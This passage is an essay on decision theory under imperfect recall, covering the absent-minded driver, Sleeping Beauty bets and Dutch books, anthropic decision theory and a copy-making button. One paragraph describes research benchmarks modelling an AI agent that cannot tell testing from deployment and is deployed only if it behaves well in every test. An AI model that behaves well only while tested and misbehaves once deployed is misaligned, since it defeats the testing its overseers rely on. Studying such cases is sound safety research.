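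The standard example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man sits in a bar, planning his drive home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0 to him. The second leads home, which is worth 4. If he passes both, he can't turn back and has to sleep at a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. He knows all of this while still in the bar.

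The driver exists whatever he does and always reaches the first intersection, but he faces a second decision only if he continues at the first. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that this breaks a rule of Leonard Savage's theory of choice, in which the possible states of the world must not depend on what the agent does. "I am at the second intersection" can be true only if the driver continued at the first. Unlike the earlier cases, this one doesn't require putting a value on a decision that never comes up, because the payoffs depend only on where the driver spends the night.

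### The plan made in the bar

The driver can't tell the intersections apart, so he has to use the same policy at both. Let c be the probability that he continues at any intersection he reaches, with a fresh random draw each time.

EU(c) = (1 − c) × 0 + c(1 − c) × 4 + c² × 1 = 4c − 3c²

Always exiting is worth 0, always continuing is worth 1, and tossing a fair coin at each intersection is worth 1.25. The best policy is to continue with probability 2/3, which is worth 4/3. A UDT agent adopts this policy and follows it on the road, without needing a belief about which intersection it has reached.

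Randomising helps the driver, though it can't normally beat the best definite plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that it can do so only in problems where the same decision may come up twice in one history. To get home, the driver must do different things at two places he can't tell apart, so no definite plan will get him there.

Out of 900 drives under the best policy, an average of 300 end at the first exit, 200 at home and 400 at the motel. The total payoff is 200 × 4 + 400 × 1 = 1,200, or 4/3 per drive.

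### Second thoughts on the road

Suppose the driver can't randomise. In the bar he plans to continue, because that gets him 1 rather than 0. When he reaches an intersection, he thinks it equally likely to be either one, so exiting now seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2. He wants to change his plan, though he has learnt nothing he didn't expect and his preferences are the same. But if he decides to exit, he should infer that he would have exited at the first opportunity. He must then be at the first intersection, where he should continue.

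Randomising makes this circularity less obvious, but the driver still has to compare his plan with the alternatives when he reaches an intersection, and for that he needs a probability of being at the first intersection. Thirding, which SIA recommends, weights each intersection by how often it occurs. The 900 drives pass through 900 first intersections and 600 second ones, so his credence in being at the first is 900/1,500, or 3/5. Halfing, the SSA answer, gives every drive the same weight and splits it equally between the intersections on that drive. The 300 short drives count fully towards the first intersection and the 600 longer ones count half, so his credence is (300 + 300)/900, or 2/3.

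A CDT agent holds fixed what he does at the other intersection, since his present act affects at most whether he gets there. If he expects to continue there with probability 2/3, continuing from the first intersection is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. With thirding, his two acts compare as follows.

EU(exit) = 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

EU(continue) = 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. With halfing, he does have one.

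EU(exit) = 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 4 = 4/3

EU(continue) = 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3

The CDT halfer would rather continue than randomise. He is content only if he expects to continue about 74% of the time, and that policy is worth 1.316 in the bar, slightly less than 4/3. (Piccione and Rubinstein also show that a halfer who judges each bet separately can accept bets that lose money overall.)

The CDT thirder's indifference gives him no reason to follow the plan either. By his own figures, exiting for certain is just as good as randomising. He stays near 2/3 because any drift away from it corrects itself. If he expected to continue only half the time, continuing would be worth 2 and exiting 4/3. If he expected always to continue, exiting would be worth 2 and continuing 1. The man choosing between Damascus and Aleppo is in a similar position.

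### Letting one choice stand for both

An EDT agent instead treats the policy he settles on now as evidence that he uses it at both intersections, since he is the same person in the same state of mind. If he is also a thirder, his credence that he is at the first intersection is 1/(1 + c), which varies with the policy he is considering. A policy is worth 4c − 3c² from the first intersection and 4 − 3c from the second.

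EU(c) = [1 × (4c − 3c²) + c × (4 − 3c)] / (1 + c) = (8c − 6c²) / (1 + c)

This is highest when c is √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. The EDT thirder values that policy at 1.67 and the original plan at 1.60. In the bar, however, the new policy was worth only 1.275.

He goes wrong by counting the linked choices twice. Thirding gives a drive with two intersections twice the weight of a drive with one, and EDT then credits the choice at each intersection with the whole drive's payoff. Under the original plan, the 900 drives earn 1,200 in total. Each of the 600 drives that earn anything passes two intersections, so its payoff is counted twice, and the average per intersection is 2,400/1,500 = 1.60. If he continues only 53% of the time, the drives' total earnings fall to about 1,148, but the number of intersections they pass falls to about 1,375, so the average per intersection rises to 1.67.

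The EDT agent avoids the double counting if he is a halfer who keeps each whole drive at its prior probability. His expected payoff is then 4c − 3c², the same as he calculated in the bar, so he chooses c = 2/3. He doesn't need to work out which intersection he is at. A halfer who starts with that question can still go wrong. If he gives the first intersection a credence of 1 − c/2 and then uses the coin's ordinary chances for the rest of the drive, his expected payoff comes to 6c − 6.5c² + 1.5c³, and he continues only about 58% of the time. That credence is inconsistent with those chances. At c = 2/3, half of his credence in the first intersection comes from drives that end there, yet he gives himself only a one-third chance of exiting there.

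| How the driver reasons | Chance of continuing | Worth in the bar |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with thirding | 2/3 | 1.333 |
| CDT with halfing | 0.743 | 1.316 |
| EDT with thirding | 0.528 | 1.275 |
| EDT with whole-drive halfing | 2/3 | 1.333 |

Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a driver who follows neither CDT nor EDT. He takes his credence of 3/5 from the old plan and holds it fixed while choosing a new policy for both intersections. A CDT agent would also hold the choice at the other intersection fixed, while an EDT agent would let both the credence and the other choice change. This driver calculates that he should continue with probability 1/3, but if he had planned on 1/3 all along, his credence would have been different. The only policy he would not want to revise is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an expected payoff of just 1.185 when calculated in the bar.

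Philosophers and economists disagree about how much of a paradox is left. Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, argues that the paradox arises only for thirders. A thirder has to explain why the plan he valued at 4/3 in the bar seems to be worth 8/5 when he reaches an intersection, whereas the EDT halfer still values it at 4/3. But halfing alone doesn't remove the paradox, because the CDT halfer wants to depart from the plan and continue. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* holds that the driver's changing evaluations give him no real reason to abandon his strategy, so the danger of inconsistency is only apparent. That is right about the CDT thirder and the EDT halfer, but the other two in the table would change the plan if they could.

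### Can he choose for both intersections at once?

CDT and EDT disagree here, as they do elsewhere, about whether the driver should treat his other choice as fixed. Wittbrodt (2026), in *Bargaining with Absentmindedness*, follows an argument by the game theorists Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry that an absent-minded person can't choose at every exit simultaneously. If he departs from his plan at one intersection, he will have forgotten by the next and will act as he normally would. An EDT agent can grant this but reply that the same reasoning will probably lead him to depart from the plan again.

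Piccione and Rubinstein saw some appeal in both assumptions but thought neither was always valid. They had no firm view on how to resolve the paradox, but they called commitment to the best plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior". The choice between the assumptions matters less here than in Newcomb's problem, because the driver gets back to 2/3 with either one if it is combined with suitable beliefs.

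Wittbrodt applies the causal version to bargaining. A proposer makes offers over several rounds to a respondent who can't tell which round it is, and if the last round passes without a deal, both get nothing. Rejecting an offer is like continuing along the highway, since it leads to another offer unless it was the last round. A respondent with perfect memory would accept anything in the last round, so the proposer could get its way from the start. An absent-minded respondent may refuse even then, because it can't rule out a better offer later, and a proposer who knows this may concede. Wittbrodt shows that equilibrium behaviour is the same as if the respondent had committed beforehand to a single rule for all rounds, so forgetting gives it something like the power to bind itself that the hitchhiker lacked.

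There is more than one equilibrium, however. In one, the proposer always makes the offer it prefers and the respondent always accepts. In another, which exists if the respondent is patient enough, the respondent would refuse that offer and gets the one it wants. So holding an agent's other choices fixed doesn't by itself determine which equilibrium it will follow.

### Why two of the pairings work

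The driver's figures are an instance of a general result. Under policy c, he passes through 1 + c intersections on average. With thirding, a CDT agent's advantage from continuing over exiting is (4 − 6c)/(1 + c). The numerator is the slope of 4c − 3c², the policy's value in the bar. The CDT thirder is therefore indifferent exactly where that slope is zero, including at the peak.

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, prove this for any finite problem in which one agent forgets things. If the agent becomes slightly more likely to take an act whenever it faces a given decision, the policy's value changes at a rate equal to the expected number of times the agent faces that decision, multiplied by the CDT thirder's expected utility for the act. Thirding gives the right weights because it counts each occasion once,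 and CDT then counts only the effects of the choice made on that occasion.

Three kinds of policy form a hierarchy, according to a theorem they attribute to Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, two of the paper's four authors:

- Every ex ante optimal policy is one that an EDT halfer would not want to change.
- Every policy that an EDT halfer would not want to change is one that a CDT thirder would not want to change.

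The halfing here is the whole-history kind, called "generalized double halving". Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved that a CDT thirder has no reason to depart from an optimal policy. Tewolde and colleagues also cite the philosopher R. A. Briggs among those who worked out which decision theory suits halfers and which suits thirders, a question that arose over bets in the Sleeping Beauty problem. When no decision recurs within a history, the two pairings allow the same policies.

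These results don't help EDT or CDT agents in the Prometheus problem. They assume that what an agent does at a decision can't affect whether it reaches that decision for the first time. The driver's problem meets this condition because every drive passes the first intersection, so he rules out no drives when he updates on having reached an intersection. Prometheus's people do rule out histories when they update on existing, and how likely those histories were depends on the policy. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines whether the CDT result extends to problems with predictors if the agent thinks it may be inside a prediction.

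### Policies that pass the test and do badly

A CDT thirder who has adopted the best policy has no reason to change it, but the same can be true of one who has adopted a much worse policy.

Suppose instead that the first exit is worth 1, the second exit is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 4. The value of a policy is then (1 − c) + 4c², and the best policy is to always continue, which is worth 4. A CDT thirder who always exits is certain that he is at the first intersection. Exiting gets him 1, while continuing would take him to the second intersection, where he expects to exit and get 0. So he exits. His only mistake is to overlook the possibility of changing his mind at both intersections.

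Continuing with probability 1/8 also passes his test. His credence that he is at the first intersection is then 8/9, and exiting and continuing both have an expected utility of 8/9.

EU(exit) = 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 0 = 8/9

EU(continue) = 8/9 × (1/8 × 4 + 7/8 × 0) + 1/9 × 4 = 8/9

Viewed from the bar, this policy is worth 15/16, the lowest value of any policy in this version. A CDT thirder who checks one decision at a time can't tell this minimum from a maximum, because the slope is zero at both. An EDT halfer compares whole policies, so he continues every time and gets 4.

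EDT with halfing can also fail if the agent faces more than one kind of decision. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, an agent chooses between Left, Centre and Right. If it chooses Left, it faces the same choice again without knowing that it has already chosen. The other choices mostly lead to a decision between X and Y. The agent gets 5 for choosing Left, then Right, then X; 1 for choosing Right immediately and then Y; and nothing otherwise. The best policy is to toss a coin between Left and Right each time and then choose X, which is worth 5 × ½ × ½ = 5/4.

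A CDT thirder and an EDT halfer can each keep a worse policy. A CDT thirder that always chooses Centre and would choose X gets 0, but it has no reason to change because no single departure from that policy reaches the payoff of 5. An EDT halfer with the same policy would switch to tossing the coin. However, an EDT halfer whose policy is Right followed by Y gets 1 and keeps that policy. If it changed only its first kind of choice, it would lose part of the 1, and if it changed only Y to X, it would lose all of it. It would have to change both together to get 5/4, but the EDT calculation varies only the decision the agent is currently making.

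UDT picks the best policy in all these examples. A CDT or EDT agent can get the same result by working out the best plan while still in the bar, then checking on the road that it has no reason to depart from that plan. The check is useful only if the agent has already found the best plan.

### How hard it is to find the best plan

For the driver, finding the best plan takes one line of calculus. With more decisions and more forgetting, the value of a policy is a polynomial in many variables, which may have many local maxima and minima. Tewolde and colleagues show that deciding whether any policy reaches a given value is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every such problem quickly as the problems grow. This holds even when the agent faces only one kind of decision and no history is more than three steps long.

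Policies that satisfy a CDT thirder, or "CDT equilibria", are easier to find, because a program can start with any policy and keep making small improvements until none is left. At least one always exists, since the best policy is one of them. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extend the approach to games with several players and show that every finite game has such an equilibrium. Still, finding one isn't always quick. Tewolde and colleagues prove that even getting very close to one is at least as hard as any problem in CLS, a class that covers searches for a point where a local improvement method would stop. Deciding whether a problem has a CDT equilibrium worth at least a given amount is NP-hard, so an agent that has found one has no generally fast way to learn whether a better one exists.

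*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters in practice, using the first set of benchmarks for such problems. One of its small examples amounts to a driver with three intersections, who gets 10 for exiting at the third, 1 for passing all three and 0 for exiting earlier. The best policy is to continue with probability 20/27 at each intersection, which gives an expected payoff of about 1.83. Always exiting gives 0, but it is also a CDT equilibrium, because a driver who continued just once would exit at the second intersection and still get 0.

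Some of the larger benchmarks resemble the driver's problem but concern AI systems. A developer tests an agent in simulation and deploys it only if it behaves well every time, and the agent can't tell a test from deployment. Behaving well in a test is like driving on, since it leads to another decision, while misbehaving there ends the problem with no payoff. In a second group of problems, a program searches for suitable candidates, such as blood donors, and has to forget anyone it finds unsuitable. The third group is randomly generated.

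The team ran eight methods on 61 problems. Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best policy if it finishes, finished on only 28% of them. It failed on simulation problems with more than about 100,000 decision points and outcomes, and on other problems with more than about 20,000. The remaining methods searched only for CDT equilibria. Ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the steepest direction, reached one on 72% of the problems. A version of regret matching, a technique from poker programs that shifts probability towards acts that would have done better so far, reached one on 90%. Regret matching also matched the highest value found by any method on 70% of the problems, compared with 44% for gradient descent. An adaptive form of gradient descent converged most often, on 98% of the problems, but the team tried 27 settings for it on each problem, whereas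 regret matching needs no tuning.

In the reported cases where Gurobi finished and so established the best value, the equilibrium methods also reached that value. This is encouraging for anyone who has to settle for CDT equilibria, but these were the smaller problems. The paper also gives an example in which gradient descent and regret matching both converge to an equilibrium that is arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

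A driver who could count intersections would get home every time and earn 4, three times what the best forgetful policy earns. Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) study this ratio, the "value of recall", in *What You Earn from What You Learn*. They prove that determining how large it can get for a given pattern of forgetting, when the payoffs can be any non-negative numbers, is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ. This makes the problem harder than those in NP unless the two classes are the same. Their proof covers agents that forget what they saw or did but never face the same decision twice in one history, so it doesn't apply to the driver. Berker and others had already found a fast method for problems like his, which have repeated decisions and no outside chance events.

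## Copies made by a coin toss and copies made by choice

Just as the absent-minded driver can't tell two moments of his life apart, two people can be unable to tell which of them they are if nothing distinguishes them or their surroundings. In Nick Bostrom's incubator case, a machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates one person, and on tails it creates two identical people in separate, identical rooms. Whoever wakes up knows how the machine works but not how the coin landed. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) turns this into a decision by offering each person a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails and asking how much she should be willing to pay for it.

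### Four ways to price a coupon

Let x be the price in pounds. A CDT agent holds fixed whatever anyone else buys, so only her own coupon counts.

CDT with SSA: ½(1 − x) + ½(−x) = ½ − x

CDT with SIA: ⅔(1 − x) + ⅓(−x) = ⅔ − x

An EDT agent treats buying as evidence that her twin, if she has one, buys too. If she cares about her twin's money as much as her own, she counts the payoff from tails as 2(1 − x).

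EDT with SSA: ½ × 2(1 − x) + ½(−x) = 1 − 1.5x

EDT with SIA: ⅔ × 2(1 − x) + ⅓(−x) = 4/3 − 5x/3

| | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| EDT | 2/3 | 4/5 |

A UDT agent who wants to maximise the combined winnings uses the coin's ordinary odds and one policy for everyone. Her expected total is also 1 − 1.5x, so she pays up to two thirds of a pound for the coupon. At 60p, the policy of buying earns 10p on average, but the CDT agent with SSA declines. At 75p, it loses 12.5p on average, but the EDT agent with SIA buys. As with the driver, CDT with SIA and EDT with SSA act in line with the best policy.

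The EDT prices apply only if the agent cares about her twin. If she cares only about her own coupon, the twin's purchase adds nothing to her total, and she pays what a CDT agent with the same probabilities pays. So someone who stops buying at two thirds of a pound could be a causal thirder, an evidential halfer who cares about her twin, or an evidential thirder who doesn't.

Bets alone therefore can't settle the probability of heads, and philosophers still argue about it on other grounds. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, supposes that Sleeping Beauty dreams. She gives heads a probability of 1/2 while dreaming, but when she wakes and takes into account that she has been woken today, the probability drops below 1/2. This argument uses only principles that halfers of David Lewis's school accept. With two further assumptions about her beliefs while dreaming, the probability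 becomes 1/3.

### Deciding without self-locating probabilities

Armstrong leaves that argument aside. Over many repetitions of the experiment, a third of the wakings follow heads, but the coin lands heads in half of the experiments. He thinks the idea of probability doesn't determine whether to count wakings or experiments. His "anthropic decision theory" uses only what halfers and thirders agree on: the coin's ordinary odds, the fact that the copies are identical, and what the copies value. He describes it as the version of UDT and FDT for problems of this kind and derives its answers from three principles.

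- **Consistency over time.** An agent can commit herself to a future decision, unless her later self will have forgotten the commitment or will have different preferences. On Sunday, Beauty can bind both her Monday and her Tuesday selves, but on Monday she can't bind her Tuesday self.
- **Irrelevant outside details.** If identical agents face the same choices, with the same consequences and probabilities, they should decide alike however the two situations came about.
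- **Irrelevant inside details.** Identical copies must choose alike, so no outcome in which one buys and the other refuses is possible. If two problems have the same possible joint decisions, and these have the same value for each agent, the agents should decide alike in both.

Suppose Beauty gives all her winnings to a cause, or wants to maximize everyone's total welfare. On Sunday she sees that her later selves would buy one coupon on heads and two on tails, so she commits them to buying at any price x below 2/3. If she cares about the average welfare of her copies instead, the second coupon adds nothing, so the policy is worth ½(1 − x) − ½x and the limit is 1/2. In the incubator case, nobody existed on Sunday to make the commitment, but by the second principle both answers still apply.

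An agent who cares about average welfare also has to decide whose welfare to include. If the average includes n people besides the copies, her top price is 2(1 + n)/(4 + 3n). This is 50p when there is nobody else, 57p with one other person and 65p with ten, approaching 67p as n grows. The difficulty here lies in the agent's values, but Armstrong points out that SSA has a similar one, since widening the reference class changes its probabilities.

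Selfish agents are harder to classify, because "myself" can mean two things once there are copies. Call the two possible people Beauty and Snow White, and suppose that on heads the machine is equally likely to make either one. Under what Armstrong calls physical selfishness, Beauty cares only about the person who is physically her. If the machine makes only Snow White, nothing that happens matters to Beauty. On the psychological view, a lone Snow White counts as Beauty because she has the same mind.

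| What happens (prior probability) | Sum of welfare | Average welfare | Beauty, physically selfish | Beauty, psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists (1/4) | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists (1/4) | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist (1/2) | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Top price | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The physically selfish agent's expected value is ½ − ¾x, half that of the agent who sums welfare, so both stop buying at the same price. The psychologically selfish agent has the same figures as the agent who averages welfare. In each case, the third principle implies that agents with matching figures make the same decisions. Armstrong concludes that selfishness is not one stable set of preferences. We never have to choose between its two meanings in everyday life, because each of us has only one body and one stream of memories.

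### What a causal decision theorist can object to

Armstrong expects causal decision theorists to object to the third principle on the grounds that buying a coupon in one room doesn't cause anyone to buy one in the other, so treating the two decisions as linked assumes something like EDT from the start. He answers that all agents, including causal ones, would want others to follow the principle, and suggests thinking of it as a deal that selfish agents would like everyone to keep. A CDT agent would sign such a deal if her signing caused her twin to sign, but in the incubator each person is alone in a room and has no way to make a deal.

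The complaint matters less for selfish agents than it seems to, because one agent's coupon doesn't affect the other's payoff. A CDT agent can reach either of the two selfish prices without linking decisions, by choosing SSA or SIA. The complaint matters more for agents who sum welfare, because a causal halfer with that goal won't pay more than 50p and so misses profitable bets.

The second principle is also open to doubt. Armstrong motivates it by imagining that Beauty has forgotten everything before Monday. She wouldn't pay to have those memories back while she decides, so it seems not to matter whether there was a Sunday. A causalist can reply, as the hitchhiker's critics do, that having made a promise differs from being someone who would have made one. Still, the principle is a weaker assumption here than it would be in the Prometheus problem, because the coin toss determines who exists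 in the incubator and no policy about coupons changes anyone's chance of being there.

To cover agents who are not identical, Armstrong introduces the self-confirming linking. A linking is a restriction on the joint decisions two agents could reach, such as "we will both choose the same". It is self-confirming if believing it leads the agents to choose in a way that makes it true. "We will choose differently" is not self-confirming for identical agents, because both would reason from it in the same way and so choose alike. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any other agent that would do the same, then maximises expected utility given that linking and the ordinary odds.

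Suppose each person independently has a 50% chance of valuing the coupon at 5p more because they like its colour. The two can still rely on choosing alike when the price is below 2/3 of a pound or more than 5p above it. In between, if both assumed they would choose alike, one might want to buy and the other not, which would make the assumption false. Armstrong adds that even CDT can be seen as adopting a linking, one that treats the other agent's decision as independent. He doesn't present the extended theory as ideal. Agents who differ may disagree about how to share the gains, so the theory needs an agreed way of dividing them.

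### A sure loss for evidential Beauties

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one but that together guarantee her a loss. Christopher Hitchcock devised one against halfers. On Sunday, Beauty can bet 15 on tails at even odds, and at each waking she can bet 10 on heads at even odds. A causal halfer finds every bet fair, so she would accept them all for a tiny bonus. If the coin lands heads, she loses 15 and wins 10. If it lands tails, she wins 15 and loses 10 twice, so she is 5 worse off either way.

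An evidential halfer avoids the loss, as Kai Draper and Joel Pust pointed out. When she considers the second bet, she counts both tails wakings and gets an expected value of ½ × 10 − ½ × 20 = −5, so she refuses it. A causal halfer might not see her own loss as a problem. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* compares such bets to a twin prisoner's dilemma in which two people can each open a box. Opening it is better for each of them whatever the other does, but if both do so, each has an even chance of gaining $60 or losing $80, which is $10 worse on average than leaving both boxes shut. Anyone who would open the box when the other person is their clone already accepts losses of this kind.

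Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, found a set of bets that an EDT agent accepts but that together guarantee a loss, whether the agent is a halfer or a thirder. In his version, Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and forgets the first waking. One coin toss decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. The four colour sequences are equally likely.

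Before the experiment, Beauty can buy a bet for 20 that pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can buy a bet for 24 that pays 33 if the second coin landed on "opposite". The bookmaker offers nothing in a grey room. If she accepts every bet, her gains and losses are as follows.

| | White, then grey | White, then black | Black, then white | Black, then grey |
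|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday | +22 | −20 | −20 | +22 |
| Monday | −24 | +9 | +9 | −24 |
| Tuesday | no bet | +9 | +9 | no bet |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

On Sunday the first bet is worth ½ × 22 − ½ × 20 = 1, so both CDT and EDT agents buy it. If she then wakes in a white room, three of the sequences remain possible, each with exactly one white-room waking and one other waking. Halfers and thirders therefore agree that each of the three has probability 1/3 and that "opposite" has probability 2/3.

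The CDT agent expects the second bet to pay ⅔ × 33 = 22. It costs 24, so she refuses.

The EDT agent knows she would face the same problem in a black room, so accepting now is strong evidence that she also accepts there. If the coin came up "opposite", she is in a white room on one day and a black room on the other, and gains 18 in total. If it came up "grey", she loses 24.

EU(accept) = ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = 4

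So she accepts, in black rooms as well as white ones, and is sure to lose 2.

She goes wrong by counting only some of the bets in black rooms. Accepting in a black room would cost her 24 if the sequence were black then grey, but seeing a white room has ruled that sequence out. She therefore counts the black-room bet only in cases where it wins. A UDT agent sets a policy before seeing any colour, when accepting the second bet is worth ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −3, so she buys only the Sunday bet.

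This doesn't contradict the earlier result that EDT with halfing preserves the best policy, because that version of EDT treats an agent's choice as evidence only about occasions on which she has the same information. An EDT agent who treated her choice in one colour of room as no evidence about her choice in the other would calculate ⅔ × 9 − ⅓ × 24 = −2 and refuse. But it is hard to see what would justify this, since any reason she has to accept in a white room is equally a reason to accept in a black one, and an agent who cares about what her choice indicates should take that into account.

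*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends combining EDT with SIA or a form of SSA, and attributes the usual objections, including Dutch books, to a perspective it calls "pragmatism". One can hold that beliefs should fit the evidence whether or not they make money. Conitzer's bets count against the way EDT uses beliefs, not against this view, because the causal agent who refuses the second bet has the same beliefs as the evidential agent who buys it.

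### Betting a share of one's wealth

Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, objects that these arguments treat money as if it were utility. A bettor who maximises expected money would stake everything on Sunday and again at each waking. She would end half of all experiments with eight times her wealth and the other half with nothing, so repeated play would eventually ruin her. Abramowitz instead has Beauty follow John Kelly's rule of maximising the long-run growth of her wealth. Each time she wakes, she can bet a share b of it on tails at even odds.

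Judged before the experiment, the growth rate is

½ log(1 − b) + ½ × 2 log(1 + b)

because tails lets her bet twice. The best share is b = 1/3. A thirder who considers a single bet on waking maximises ⅓ log(1 − b) + ⅔ log(1 + b), which is the same function on a smaller scale, so she also stakes a third. A halfer who considers a single bet finds even odds on a fair coin and stakes nothing.

Abramowitz compares halfers and thirders who judge each bet separately, as CDT does. Adding EDT agents, who count both wakings if the coin lands tails, gives the same pattern as the coupon.

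| | Share staked | Long-run growth per experiment |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with SSA | 0 | 0% |
| CDT with SIA | 1/3 | 8.9% |
| EDT with SSA | 1/3 | 8.9% |
| EDT with SIA | 3/5 | 1.2% |

Abramowitz also proves that no Dutch book works against a thirder who accepts only bets that she expects, by her own probabilities, to make her wealth grow. A halfer who follows the same rule can be Dutch booked. Suppose she is offered a Sunday bet that doubles her wealth on tails and loses slightly more than a third of it on heads. At each waking, she is offered another that adds half to her wealth on heads and loses slightly less than a third of it on tails. She accepts every bet and finishes with slightly less than she started with on heads, and about eight ninths of it on tails. An evidential halfer would refuse the waking bet, because losing almost a third twice on tails outweighs gaining a half once on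 heads.

So the advantage of two of the pairings doesn't depend on valuing every pound equally. The objection to the older Dutch books is weaker, because it holds only if Hitchcock's and Conitzer's figures are sums of money. If they are utilities, they already include the agent's attitude to risk.

### A button that makes copies

In all these cases, a coin determines how many people there are. In the following constructed case, the agent determines it. If you press a button in front of you, you receive 100 and a machine makes nine copies of you, each of whom loses 20. If you don't press it, you get nothing and the machine makes no copies. Each copy has your memories up to the moment before you pressed the button, and wakes up in front of a similar button that does nothing. So anyone facing a button, including you, can't be sure whether they are the original or a copy. We assume for now that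 a life apart from these gains and losses has a value of 0, the same as never existing.

Suppose you care only about what happens to the person now facing the button, and let r be your probability that you are the original. By CDT,

EU(press) = 100r − 20(1 − r)

EU(leave) = 0 × r − 20(1 − r)

If you are the original, pressing gains you 100. If you are a copy, you have lost 20 whether or not you press. Pressing is therefore better by 100r, where r is the probability that you are the original. Pressing is still better if you are sure you will press. In that case r is 1/10, so pressing is worth −8 and not pressing is worth −18.

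An EDT agent lets r vary with the act. The copies reason exactly as the original does, so if you press the button, the original pressed it. There are then ten of you, and the probability that you are the original is 1/10. If you don't press it, the original didn't, so there are no copies and you must be the original.

EU(press) = 1/10 × 100 − 9/10 × 20 = −8

EU(leave) = 0

The EDT agent refuses to press. Her figures are the same under SSA and SIA, because only one world is possible given her act. She would press if the machine made fewer than five copies, since the original's gain of 100 would exceed the copies' combined losses.

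She is as certain that she exists as she was in the Prometheus problem, but here she doesn't know which person she is, and her choice is evidence about that.

*Simulation argument meets decision theory*, a LessWrong post by a user called pallas, describes a closely related case. Person X can press "sim", which creates 1,000 simulated copies of her, or "not sim". X gets 1 for "sim" and 0.9 for "not sim", while a copy gets 0.2 for "sim" and 0.1 for "not sim". "Sim" therefore gives the chooser 0.1 more whether she is X or a copy. But someone who picks "sim" has only a 1 in 1,001 chance of being X, so she should expect slightly more than 0.2, while someone who picks "not sim" is certainly X and gets 0.9. Several readers thought there was nothing to discuss beyond the 0.1 advantage until they saw this difference in expected payoffs, and then compared the problem to Newcomb's.

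One of them argued for "sim" all the same. Erasing the evidence of global warming from everyone's mind would make people expect a better future without giving them one. Likewise, pressing "sim" leaves X less sure of being X but no worse off. The same is true of the original in front of the copying button. The comparison fits the others less well, because hiding the evidence doesn't change the climate, whereas pressing the copying button creates nine people who each lose 20. A self-interested agent could ignore them if she knew she wasn't one of them, but she doesn't know that.

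EDT also has a problem, however. Suppose a label under each button reads "original" or "copy". An EDT agent who reads "original" will press, because she knows she isn't a copy. Deciding to read the label is therefore evidence that the original read hers and pressed, so reading is worth −8 and not reading is worth 0. Like the EDT hitchhiker, she does better by not knowing which she is, even though she could read the label for free.

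### Whose welfare the prior counts

A UDT agent compares two histories, one with ten people and one with a single person. She can't decide what to do from the prior alone, because the first history is good for one of the ten and bad for the other nine. A reader of pallas's post asked "best outcome for whom?" when trying to work out an updateless answer.

The agent presses if it evaluates the choice from the prior standpoint of the original, who existed before anyone reached a button, because pressing is then worth +100. It refuses if it takes the prior standpoint of someone equally likely to be any of the people who will exist, which makes pressing worth −8, or if it adds up everybody's welfare, which makes pressing worth 100 − 9 × 20 = −80. All three evaluations are updateless. "Self-interest" could mean either of the first two, just as it could mean two things for Beauty and Snow White.

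The disagreement disappears if the original and all the copies share the goal of maximising total welfare. For a CDT agent with that goal, pressing lowers total welfare by 80 if she is the original and has no effect if she is a copy. The expected value of pressing is therefore 80r lower than that of not pressing, so she refuses as long as she has any chance of being the original.

| What the agent cares about | CDT | EDT | UDT |
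|---|---|---|---|
| The person facing the button | Press (+100r) | Refuse (−8) | +100 or −8, depending on who that is beforehand |
| Average welfare | Refuse (−8r) | Refuse (−8) | Refuse (−8) |
| Total welfare | Refuse (−80r) | Refuse (−80) | Refuse (−80) |

In the coupon case, CDT needed SIA to reach the best policy. Here only one button works, so the CDT agent gets the right answer whatever nonzero value of r she starts with. She can also refuse to press without caring about strangers if she regards a copy with her memories as a continuation of herself, as one of pallas's readers suggested. Pressing then causes nine of her ten futures to go badly, and CDT counts that like any other effect.

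The verdicts change again if the copies' lives are worth something. Let L be the value of a life apart from the button's effects. Total welfare is 10L − 80 if the agent presses and L if she doesn't, so an agent who cares about the total presses if L is more than about 8.9. CDT and UDT agents with that goal still agree. Average welfare is L − 8 with pressing and L without, so an agent who cares about the average refuses however good the lives are. At L = 50, pressing gives each copy a life worth 30 and raises the total from 50 to 420, but lowers the average from 50 to 42.

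The self-interested EDT agent also compares L − 8 with L, and refuses. She considers how well off she is likely to be, given that she is someone, and does not count it as a benefit that the nine copies get lives they would otherwise not have had. Whether to count this did not matter with the coupon, because its buyers could not affect who existed. A physically selfish agent there could give worlds without her any fixed value and still name the same price. That value matters with the button because, from a copy's standpoint, a policy of pressing brings a life worth L − 20 instead of no life at all.

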